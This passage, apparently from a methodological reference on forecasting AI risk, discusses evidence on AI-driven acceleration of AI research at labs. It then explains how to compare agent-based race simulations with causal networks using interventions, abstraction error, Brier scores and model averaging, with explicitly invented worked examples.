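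The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three methods agreed in August, but the forecasts still moved by a year or more by November. Most of the new methods draw on data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, but that estimate predates the November evidence.

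Aggregate models also differ in which feedback loops they include. According to *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson's 2023 model covers hardware research and growing investment, while the paper's own model concentrates on software after full automation. The AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of hardware research. Lifland corrects for this by shortening his own forecast for the period after full coding automation.

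### A leading and a following economy

Even if the loop is strong, a leader's advantage may not last. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models two economies after AGI exists and asks whether the gap between them closes or grows. The model tracks the gaps in technology (x), in how widely each economy uses AI (z), and in hardware (h). All are logarithms of ratios, so an income gap (y) of 4.6 means that the leader is 100 times as rich. Leaving out terms for temporary head starts, the equations are:

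change in x = λₓx + β × min(z, h)

change in z = ρx + λ_z z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μy + λₕh

Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. If λₓ is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years as the follower learns from the leader. If λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, which is the research loop again. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI from wider use (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits use (τ).

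The leader can pull away even without the research loop. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, gaps grow if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

provided both λs are negative. Suppose both are −0.14, so that the right-hand side is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually halve every 17 years. If both are 0.2, the gaps double every 12 years, although each would shrink if the other did not feed it. A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily save the follower either, because the richer leader can buy more hardware.

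Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma uses Monte Carlo simulation, as the cyber-risk models do, and runs the model with thousands of combinations drawn from wide ranges. In some runs the follower catches up, and in others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The follower's actions are much more effective while the gap is small. They can delay or prevent dominance that comes from wider use and reinvestment, but they do little once the gap is driven by AI speeding up AI research.

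The share of runs that end in dominance depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not a forecast. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Since AGI exists from the start, the model can't predict when AGI will arrive.

### What aggregate models leave out

Neither model represents anyone deciding to act differently. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is clear, but it leaves out how likely labs and governments are to slow down, which policymakers need to know.

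According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. An agent-based model could include a rule such as "slow down if every close rival does" and show what happens when one lab breaks the agreement. An aggregate model, by contrast, can only take a slower pace as an input.

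An average across labs can also hide a change at the frontier. If one of five labs doubles its speed and the others don't change, the average rises by only 20%, but the lab at the frontier may be moving twice as fast. Later progress depends on how quickly the other four copy it. An agent-based model could represent these reactions, but it would need a reliable rule for each one, and the experiments with human players provide little evidence about how lab directors behave. For a forecast over the next year or so, the extra detail may add more error than it removes.

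### How strong is the loop?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They compared how fast its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised by a ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

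This figure measures the total change in pace, so a modeller has to remove whatever AI did not cause to get the strength of the loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was really 30% higher, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

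The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone fit a different pattern, a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate. Outsiders can't check which pattern is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

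Even so, METR's range is narrow enough to be useful in a model. In the three-state network, research that runs k times as fast turns a yearly chance of 0.3 into 1 − 0.7^k. These are the results if AI caused the whole acceleration:

| Speed-up from automation | Yearly chance of the second step | Transformative AI within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

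The starting state matters much more. If the world is already at high automation, the 0.5 chance per year gives a three-year probability of 0.88. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anyone using the network would have to decide whether crossing that threshold counts as "high automation".

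Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considers this very weak evidence. The figure estimates the speed-up of human work, which is a separate parameter from the pace of research. Even if it were correct, research would not go 12 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and time. If the pace of research equals labour productivity raised to some power, and research goes 1.7 times as fast, then a 12-fold productivity gain implies a power of about 0.21. If the true gain is only 4-fold, the power is 0.38, and future productivity gains would speed up research more. An exaggerated survey can therefore make the feedback loop look weaker in a model fitted to the measured pace.

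Google's statements are harder to use. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported. Its capability index had risen steadily, which suggests a total speed-up factor close to 1. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment, which are separate inputs in an aggregate model. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which is relevant to how much coding AI has automated.

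Other statements from Google, however, suggest that AI is already speeding up its AI development. According to the blog post *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI was already speeding up training and releases. In late November, The News International reported that DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

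These statements may not contradict each other. AI could do a lot of the work without making the overall trend any steeper, for instance if the easy improvements are running out. Things may also have changed between October and late November. But the executives gave no figure for the speed-up, so a modeller can only replace the October measurement with a wider range.

The difference between companies matters most for Sytsma's λₓ, which depends on whether a leader pulls away from a follower. Measuring one lab can't show this. If Anthropic has doubled its pace while DeepMind's is unchanged, the gap between them is changing faster than before, but the cause could be better management or a lucky discovery instead of the loop. Estimating λₓ would require measuring several labs, and ultimately several economies, on the same index for long enough to see whether bigger leads grow faster.

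## How can the answers of the two methods be compared?

The modeller has to supply the risk of a setback in the race game and the developers' behaviour in a causal network. To compare the two methods, the modeller has to choose a question that both can answer, then change the conditions in the same way for both.

### One question for both models

One question for both methods is how likely a developer is to suffer a setback in the short race. Nobody knows the risk, meaning the probability of a setback for a developer who is always unsafe. This example assumes that it is 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. All six numbers are invented. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. At that speed, the threshold that Han and colleagues derive is a risk of 0.78, below which imitation makes developers unsafe. The switch is gradual in the simulation, but this example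 treats it as all or nothing to keep the arithmetic short.

| Risk | Probability of this risk | Developers' conduct | Chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Unsafe | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Unsafe | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Safe | 0 |

The overall probability of a setback is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The matching network has three variables, Risk, Conduct and Setback. Risk points to Conduct, because developers respond to danger, and both point to Setback. If the modeller copies the probability table for Conduct from the race game, the network also gives 0.34.

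### Observing unsafe work and imposing it

Now suppose a journalist reveals that developers are working unsafely. This rules out a risk of 0.9, because at that level they would have been careful. The remaining risks, 0.2 and 0.7, now have probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so the chance of a setback rises to 0.34 / 0.7 = 0.49.

Suppose instead that a government in a hurry orders developers to skip their safety work. This is the intervention do(Conduct = unsafe), which deletes the arrow from Risk to Conduct. The order reveals nothing about the risk, so all three levels keep their original probabilities:

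0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.61

The two answers differ because developers who choose to work unsafely tend to do so where it is less dangerous, while an order makes them do it everywhere. An official who predicted the effect of the order from the past setback rate of unsafe developers would underestimate the risk of a setback by 12 percentage points.

A simulation can produce both numbers. For the first, the modeller runs it many times and keeps only the runs in which developers chose unsafe work. For the second, the modeller overrides the developers' decision rule. In *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018) compare causal diagrams with simulations in epidemiology and note that simulated runs are natural counterfactuals. The modeller can run the same population twice and change one thing, whereas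 a researcher with real data has to find groups of people similar enough to compare.

### A policy that the network cannot see

Suppose a government pays for faster safety testing, so that unsafe work is only 1.05 times as fast as safe work. The threshold moves to 1 − 1/(3 × 1.05) = 0.68. Developers now work safely when the risk is 0.7 and unsafely only when it is 0.2, so the simulated probability of a setback drops to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

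The network has no variable for the speed advantage. As far as it is concerned nothing has changed, and the answer is still 0.34.

| Probability of a setback | Simulation | Network without speed | Network with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Policy | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Average gap from the simulation | | 0.14 | 0 |

Adding a variable for speed, with an arrow to Conduct, fixes the problem. The table for Conduct then needs six entries instead of three, one for each combination of speed and risk.

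The original network matches the simulation when nobody intervenes and when someone fixes the risk, the developers' conduct or both. Its mistake appears only when an intervention changes something that the network leaves out, so many tests would not reveal it.

The repaired network is also reliable only for the speeds it includes. In the simulation, the middle level of risk becomes safe once the speed advantage falls below about 1.11, so a weaker policy that cuts it to 1.2 achieves nothing. Linear interpolation between the two speeds in the table would give a setback probability of about 0.15 at 1.2, but the simulation gives 0.34.

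### Measuring the gap

The average gap of 0.14 is a small example of an abstraction error, which is the average gap between a detailed model's predictions and a simpler model's over a chosen set of interventions. The definition comes from *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the work that supplied the epidemic model at the start of this reference. The paper treats both the agent-based model and the simpler model as structural causal models and connects them with two maps.

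The first map, τ, turns a state of the simulation into a state of the simpler model. In the epidemic, it takes a grid showing who is infected and returns the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. The second map, ω, turns an intervention in the simulation into an intervention in the simpler model. If the simpler model is perfect, intervening in the simulation and then summarising the result with τ gives the same answer as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to the simpler model.

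Perfection is rare, so Dyer and colleagues measure how far apart the two answers are:

abstraction error = average over interventions i of d(τ(simulation under i), simpler model under ω(i))

Here d is any measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In the race example, d is the difference between two probabilities of a setback. The map τ keeps the risk, the conduct and the setback and discards everything else. Because the network has no speed variable, ω must map "cut the speed advantage" to "do nothing". With equal weight on policy and no policy, the error is (0 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.14.

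The average error depends heavily on the weights. If the modeller gives the policy a weight of only 10%, the average falls to 0.028, even though the network's error on the policy is unchanged. Dyer and colleagues chose an average because policymakers care more about some interventions than others, and because it is easier to compute than the worst case, which an earlier definition used. They acknowledge that a low average can hide a large error on some interventions, but it does limit how common large errors are. The share of interventions, by weight, with an error of ε or more cannot exceed the average error divided by ε. With the original average of 0.14 and ε = 0.28, this limit is 0.14 / 0.28, or one half, which is exactly the policy's original weight.

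Sometimes no good intervention map exists. The simulated policy discussed earlier makes the best-connected developers permanently safe, but a network might only have a variable for the share of developers that a safety rule covers. A rule for the ten largest hubs and a rule for ten small firms would then be the same intervention in the network, although they could have very different effects in the simulation. Arnold and colleagues identify interaction between individuals as the main reason agent-based models are hard to draw as causal diagrams. When a developer's conduct depends on who its rivals are, an average over all developers leaves out part of what causes that conduct.

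Forecasters simplify in this way whenever they write about "China" or "OpenAI" as one actor. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends Dyer and colleagues' approach to study when this is legitimate. In its example, the citizens of each country vote on how much to pollute, and the paper examines how well a model with one agent per country represents them under various voting systems. With such a model, forecasters could answer questions such as how one country would react to another's policy, without simulating every voter. This work is so far a proof of concept.

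### Lockdowns in a simulated epidemic

Dyer and colleagues tested their method on the epidemic simulation. They built three simpler models that track only the three totals. One used the standard epidemic equations, another a neural network, and the third fed the equations' output into a neural network. They trained two versions of each model, each on 1,000 simulation runs. The first set of runs had no lockdowns, while the second included lockdowns that lasted five time steps and stopped all infection. They then tested every version on new runs.

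These are the average squared errors, in units of 0.1. Each is the median of five repeats.

| Simpler model | Test with lockdowns, trained without them | Test with lockdowns, trained with them | Test without lockdowns, trained without them | Test without lockdowns, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.15 | 4.36 | 18.4 |
| Neural network | 49.4 | 3.48 | 2.95 | 4.13 |
| Equations and neural network | 18.5 | 3.35 | 2.52 | 3.59 |

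Training on lockdowns cut the best model's error on the lockdown tests from 18.5 to 3.35. The neural network on its own is the clearest example of how a model can fit ordinary runs well and still predict badly under a policy. Trained without lockdowns, it predicted ordinary epidemics better than the equations did, but epidemics with lockdowns far worse.

The improvement comes with larger errors on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues call the increase minor, which is fair for the two models with neural networks, whose errors rose by about 40%. But the error of the plain equations roughly quadrupled, probably because they have too few adjustable parts to fit both situations.

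Some of the errors would have changed a decision. In the simulation, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. In five repeats, the neural network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" last, and once ranked it first. In another example, the combined model predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. After training with lockdowns, no model ranked "no lockdown" first, but the plain equations still did not rank it last in two of five repeats.

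The simpler models ran only about three times as fast as the original, so for a simulation this small the time saved is hardly worth the effort. The speedup would matter more where a language model makes every decision, as in the insurance study. But the modeller would still have to know which policies are of interest and run the full simulation under them first.

### Which tests catch a bad simplification?

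Abstraction error is one of many ways to judge a simpler model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) compares more than thirty such measures on ten systems for which scientists already know a correct simplified description. One is a gas, where simple laws about pressure and temperature summarise the motion of many particles. Another is an agent-based model of predators and prey, whose population totals follow a well-known pair of equations. Others include a computer chip and a small network similar to a language model. The researchers also made broken versions of each pair of detailed and simplified models, by altering one of the models, the map between them or the conditions, and checked which measures could tell the correct pairs from the broken ones.

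Only causal measures, which intervene in both models and compare the results, reliably separated good simpler models from bad ones, and only if they also disturbed the variables that the simpler model leaves out. Measures of how well the simpler model reproduces ordinary behaviour, how much information it preserves, and how its outputs respond to its inputs were unreliable. The race network needed the check on omitted variables. A random change to the speed advantage would have exposed its missing arrow, which interventions on Risk and Conduct would never have done.

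The paper's own version of abstraction error, which includes this check, was the only kind of measure to pass all six of the most demanding tests. For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a broken model almost every time, which is encouraging when a simulation takes a day to run.

Méloux and colleagues also show that the number of interventions needed to find a mistake grows in proportion to how rare the mistake is. If a network is wrong in one situation in a hundred, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake at least once. A model of AI catastrophe is mostly about rare situations, so a modeller would do better to test those situations deliberately than to sample at random.

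This result calls for some caution. The people who designed the winning measure also chose the systems and broke the models, and they accept that others could dispute these choices. All the simplified models in the benchmark were deterministic, while a Bayesian network gives probabilities. No measure of this kind stops a modeller from contriving a map that makes a poor model pass.

### Two models can agree and both be wrong

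A small abstraction error means that a network is a good substitute for a simulation, but the error doesn't measure how accurately the simulation represents the world.

Suppose that real developers behave like the volunteers in the race experiment, who chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. If they did the same at 20%, the probability of a setback would be 0.56 × 0.61 = 0.34, the same as under the imitation rule. But because these developers ignore the risk, their unsafe work would not be a sign of low risk, as it was under the imitation rule. The probability of a setback given unsafe work would therefore be 0.61 whether someone observed that work or imposed it.

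They may also disagree about the policy. In the experiment, unsafe work was always 1.5 times as fast, so nobody knows how the volunteers would have reacted to a smaller advantage. If they had ignored the change, as they seemed to ignore the risk, the policy would achieve nothing and the true probability would stay at 0.34. The network without the arrow would then be right, and adding the arrow would make the forecast worse even though it reduced the abstraction error to zero.

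Repeating the experiment with different speeds would settle this. It would take little effort, and a modeller would learn more about the policy from it than from any further comparison between the two models.

### Agreeing on what the question is

Computing an abstraction error requires access to both models and a map between them. But often two research groups have built separate models and can compare only the outputs. Jackson and colleagues note that this comparison is itself a challenge when the groups have modeled the same risk with different architectures.

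Much apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. The 0.34 in the race example is the probability that a particular developer has a setback. A network might instead contain the variable "at least one of five developers has a setback". If all five face the same unknown level of risk, and setbacks occur independently given that level, the probability of that is 0.60. Two modellers could therefore make the same assumptions and still report different numbers for "the risk of a setback".

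The best demonstration comes from epidemiology. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 research groups to compare the same four policies for reopening workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic, in an American county of 100,000 people in May 2020. Most of the groups' 17 models were either agent-based or compartmental (aggregate models that track the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people). For each policy, every group supplied a full probability distribution for infections, deaths, the peak number of hospital patients, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces would be closed.

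The last of these should have been easy to work out when the policy was to keep workplaces closed throughout. Yet the first-round answers varied widely, because some groups counted from the start of the forecast and others from the first stay-at-home order. One group also gave partial weight to essential businesses. After a discussion with an independent facilitator, all the groups gave the same answer. If they had published separately, readers might have mistaken the differences for scientific disagreement.

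For AI, a shared definition would have to specify at least who is harmed, how much harm counts, by what date, and what everyone else is assumed to be doing. That last assumption is easy to forget. A forecast that assumes no new regulation and one that assumes whatever regulation is likely are answers to different questions, even if both are about 2030.

### Comparing rankings instead of numbers

After the discussion, the 17 models' forecasts of infections after an immediate reopening still ranged widely, but that policy led to the most infections in every model. The overall order of the policies was also similar across models, which Shea and colleagues had not expected, given how little anyone knew at the time about whether such measures worked. In the combined forecast, keeping workplaces closed for six months cut median infections by 82% compared with opening at once, from 48,100 to 8,527.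 Waiting until cases fell to 5% of their peak cut them by 66%, and waiting until two weeks after the peak cut them by 46%.

As with the cyber-risk models, agreement on a ranking can be enough for a decision, but sometimes it mostly reflects a shared assumption. All 17 models presumably assumed that people who stay at home infect fewer people, and the ranking follows almost directly from that. Similarly, in models of AI races, a larger reward for coming first tends to make developers less careful, because the models were built to study that problem. A modeller should therefore check whether any plausible version of either model could have produced a different ranking, since the agreement adds little if none could.

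When the rankings differ, someone has to combine them. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* treats each model as a voter. One of its cases uses four simulators of foot-and-mouth disease, built for the governments of different countries. All four started from the same outbreak in a county resembling Cumbria and simulated the same five ways of controlling it by culling or vaccinating animals.

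The choice of voting rule can decide the result. For example, three of five models of AI policy might rank policy A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. If only first places count, A wins by three votes to two. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins by seven points to six. Votes also don't measure how much is at stake. If the two models that rank A last predict that it would cause a catastrophe, a cautious government should probably not adopt it on a majority of three to two.

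### Scoring forecasts that come true soon

Near-term questions give a more direct test, because their outcomes will soon be known. A modeller can use both models to forecast, for example, whether a leading lab will publish a shorter safety evaluation after its rival's next release, or whether at least two labs will sign a binding agreement by June, and then score the forecasts against what happens.

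A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If a simulation gives an event an 80% chance and a network gives it 50%, their scores are 0.04 and 0.25 if the event happens, and 0.64 and 0.25 if it doesn't.

Telling which method forecasts better can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the simulation always gives 80% and the causal network 50% for events that happen 70% of the time. The simulation is better, with an average Brier score of 0.22 against 0.25 (lower is better). But chance affects the score on each question so much that it would take about 340 unrelated questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. That many would be hard to find in AI development, because there are only a handful of leading labs and their decisions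 are closely related.

Near-term scores also test only the part of a model that bears on the question, and the race game can't be scored at all until someone decides how long a round lasts. Questions about policies are hard to score too, because only the adopted policy produces an outcome.

Shea and colleagues ran into this last problem. They found 84 real counties of about the right size that had kept a stay-at-home order until November 2020. The median county reported 48 deaths, and half reported between 27 and 71. The combined forecast for a closed county had a median of 73 deaths, with half of its probability between 12 and 228. This was respectable for a forecast made in May 2020, though vague. But the comparison tests only one of the four policies, so it does not confirm their ranking, which was the most important result.

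### Changing the same input in both

Two models can give the same forecast but react differently when an input changes. Checking for this takes little work and often shows where the models differ.

In the race example, the simulation and the repaired network both give a 0.06 probability of a setback with the policy. If the middle level of risk is lowered from 0.7 to 0.65, it falls below the policy's threshold of 0.68, and developers in the simulation are unsafe again. The simulated probability of a setback is then 0.32 with or without the policy, so a change in risk that no expert could be expected to notice has removed the policy's effect.

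The network still gives 0.06 unless somebody updates it. In its table, developers facing the middle level of risk work safely once the policy is in place, and the network has no rule for working out that this is no longer true. This shows the modeller that the network's table depends on the exact risk levels behind its labels, and that the simulation's forecast of a large benefit depends on a sharp threshold that happens to lie close to one of the inputs. Replacing the threshold with a gradual switch, or using more than three levels of risk, would make both forecasts change less abruptly.

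Shea and colleagues could not systematically trace the differences between the groups' forecasts to their causes. They asked the groups about their models' structure and assumptions, but the answers did not immediately explain the differences. The causes they later identified included genuine scientific disagreement, different calibration methods, and assumptions that the groups wished they had made differently. The forecasts would have been easier to compare if the groups had agreed in advance on a few inputs that they would all vary.

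### Averaging the models

If neither model is clearly better, a forecaster can average their forecasts. In the COVID study, Shea and colleagues gave every model equal weight and averaged the probabilities. The individual models' forecasts tended to have less than half the uncertainty of the combined one.

This uncertainty can matter for decisions. Median peak hospitalisation was about the same whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But for a county with 200 hospital beds, the combined forecast gave a 34% chance of running out of beds if workplaces reopened and an 11% chance if they stayed closed.

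Averaging the two answers is a poor response to a difference that someone can explain. The simulation gives 0.06 for the race policy and the first network gives 0.34, so their average is 0.20. That average is not a sensible compromise if the network omits speed by mistake. It is more sensible if the forecaster thinks developers may ignore speed, because it then reflects doubt about how developers behave.

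Equal weights also give too much influence to models that are nearly the same. Five networks based on Carlsmith's six premises would together get five times the weight of a single simulation, although they might contain little more information than one such network. A forecaster could give each family of models equal weight instead, but would then have to decide what counts as a family.

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights by past performance. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the simulation and the network start with equal weights, and they gave probabilities of 80% and 50% to an event that then happens. The weights become 0.62 and 0.38, and the combined forecast for the policy moves from 0.20 to 0.17.

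Jackson and colleagues recommend considering this method for AI risk and point to its success in weather forecasting, where it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models. But weather forecasters get a new outcome for the same kind of event every day. After ten events like the one above, the simulation would outweigh the network by 110 to 1. That would be justified if the events were unrelated to each other and similar to the one the forecaster cares about. If all ten concerned the same two labs in the same year, the simulation would receive almost all the weight on the basis of what is effectively one observation.

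The method also assumes that one of the models on the list is right. If all of them are wrong, it can still put nearly all the weight on the least bad one.

### Filling a network from a simulation

A modeller can combine the two methods instead of comparing them. For example, they can use a simulation to fill in a network's probability tables, rather than asking experts how a large group of competing companies would behave.

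The repaired race network is a simple case. Its table for Conduct has six combinations of speed and risk. With a simulation that includes chance, the modeller would run it 1,000 times for each combination and enter the share of runs in which developers end up unsafe. That takes 6,000 runs and leaves a margin of error of at most about three percentage points in each entry.

The modeller can then use the network to answer new questions immediately, including questions about the likely cause of an outcome. If a setback happens without the policy, the probability that the risk was 0.7 is 0.28 / 0.34, or 82%. If it happens with the policy, the risk must have been 0.2, because developers would have been safe otherwise. To get these answers from the simulation alone, the modeller would have to run it many times and discard every run without a setback.

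When filling the tables, the modeller has to set the causes from outside, not just count what happens in ordinary runs. Counting setbacks among simulated developers who *chose* unsafe work gives 0.49, which the modeller might wrongly enter as the effect of unsafe work. The correct figure for an order to work unsafely is 0.61.

The number of runs also quickly becomes unmanageable. Five inputs with four possible values each have 1,024 combinations, which require about a million runs at 1,000 per combination. The insurance study, in which a language model makes the decisions, had only three pairs of runs for its main result. A modeller who cannot run every combination can run a sample and train a simpler model to estimate the rest. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes this procedure and demonstrates it on Schelling's model of segregated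 neighbourhoods. It trains several kinds of simpler model on the same runs, compares them, and measures how strongly each input affects their predictions. Both the predictions and the measurements are approximations that the modeller has to check against the original simulation.

A table filled in this way can look more reliable than it is. A figure of 70.3% from 1,000 runs looks more like a measurement than an expert's guess of 70% does, even if the simulation's rules are guesses too.

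### Feeding a simulation from a network

In the second combination, the network supplies the simulation's uncertain inputs, and the simulation computes how developers act on them. The race example used invented probabilities for the three risk levels. A network could derive them from evidence, such as the results of safety evaluations and experts' views on how hard AI is to control. The modeller would draw a risk level from the network, run the simulation with it, and repeat.

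Suppose an evaluation finds a serious flaw in the leading AI systems. For risk levels of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the chance of such a finding is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively (again, invented numbers). After the finding, the network assigns the three risk levels probabilities of 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54. Feeding these probabilities into the race game lowers the setback probability from 0.34 to 0.29.

Bad news about the danger makes a setback slightly less likely, because it raises the probability that the risk is high enough for developers to be careful. If a government orders unsafe work despite the news, the probability of a setback is 0.78. An expert asked directly about the effect of the news might well have said that it makes setbacks more likely, but that would be true only if developers didn't react.

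Drawing all the inputs from one network also preserves the correlations between them, much as the cyber-risk models do by using one expert's answers for each run. If immature technology makes AI riskier and also makes it quicker to build carelessly, draws with a high risk will tend to have a large speed advantage too.

The main mistake to avoid is counting developers' caution twice. The race game requires the risk of a setback for a developer who is *always* unsafe. If an expert gives the overall chance of a setback instead, that number already reflects how careful the expert expects developers to be, and the simulation then accounts for their caution again. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 0.9 for reckless developers but answers 0.3 because they expect developers to be careful. The simulated developers would then be reckless, because 0.3 is far below the threshold.

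The network can also include uncertainty about the behavioural rule. Suppose the imitation rule has a probability of 50%, and the rule that developers are unsafe 56% of the time, whatever the risk or speed, has the other 50%. Before anyone adopts the policy, the forecast for it is halfway between 0.06 and 0.34, the same 0.20 as before. This is model averaging again, but the network can now update the probability of each rule from what developers do. With the original probabilities for the risk, the chance that a developer works safely once the policy is in place is 70% under the imitation rule and 44% under the other. If a developer then works safely, the probability of the imitation rule rises from 50% to 61%.
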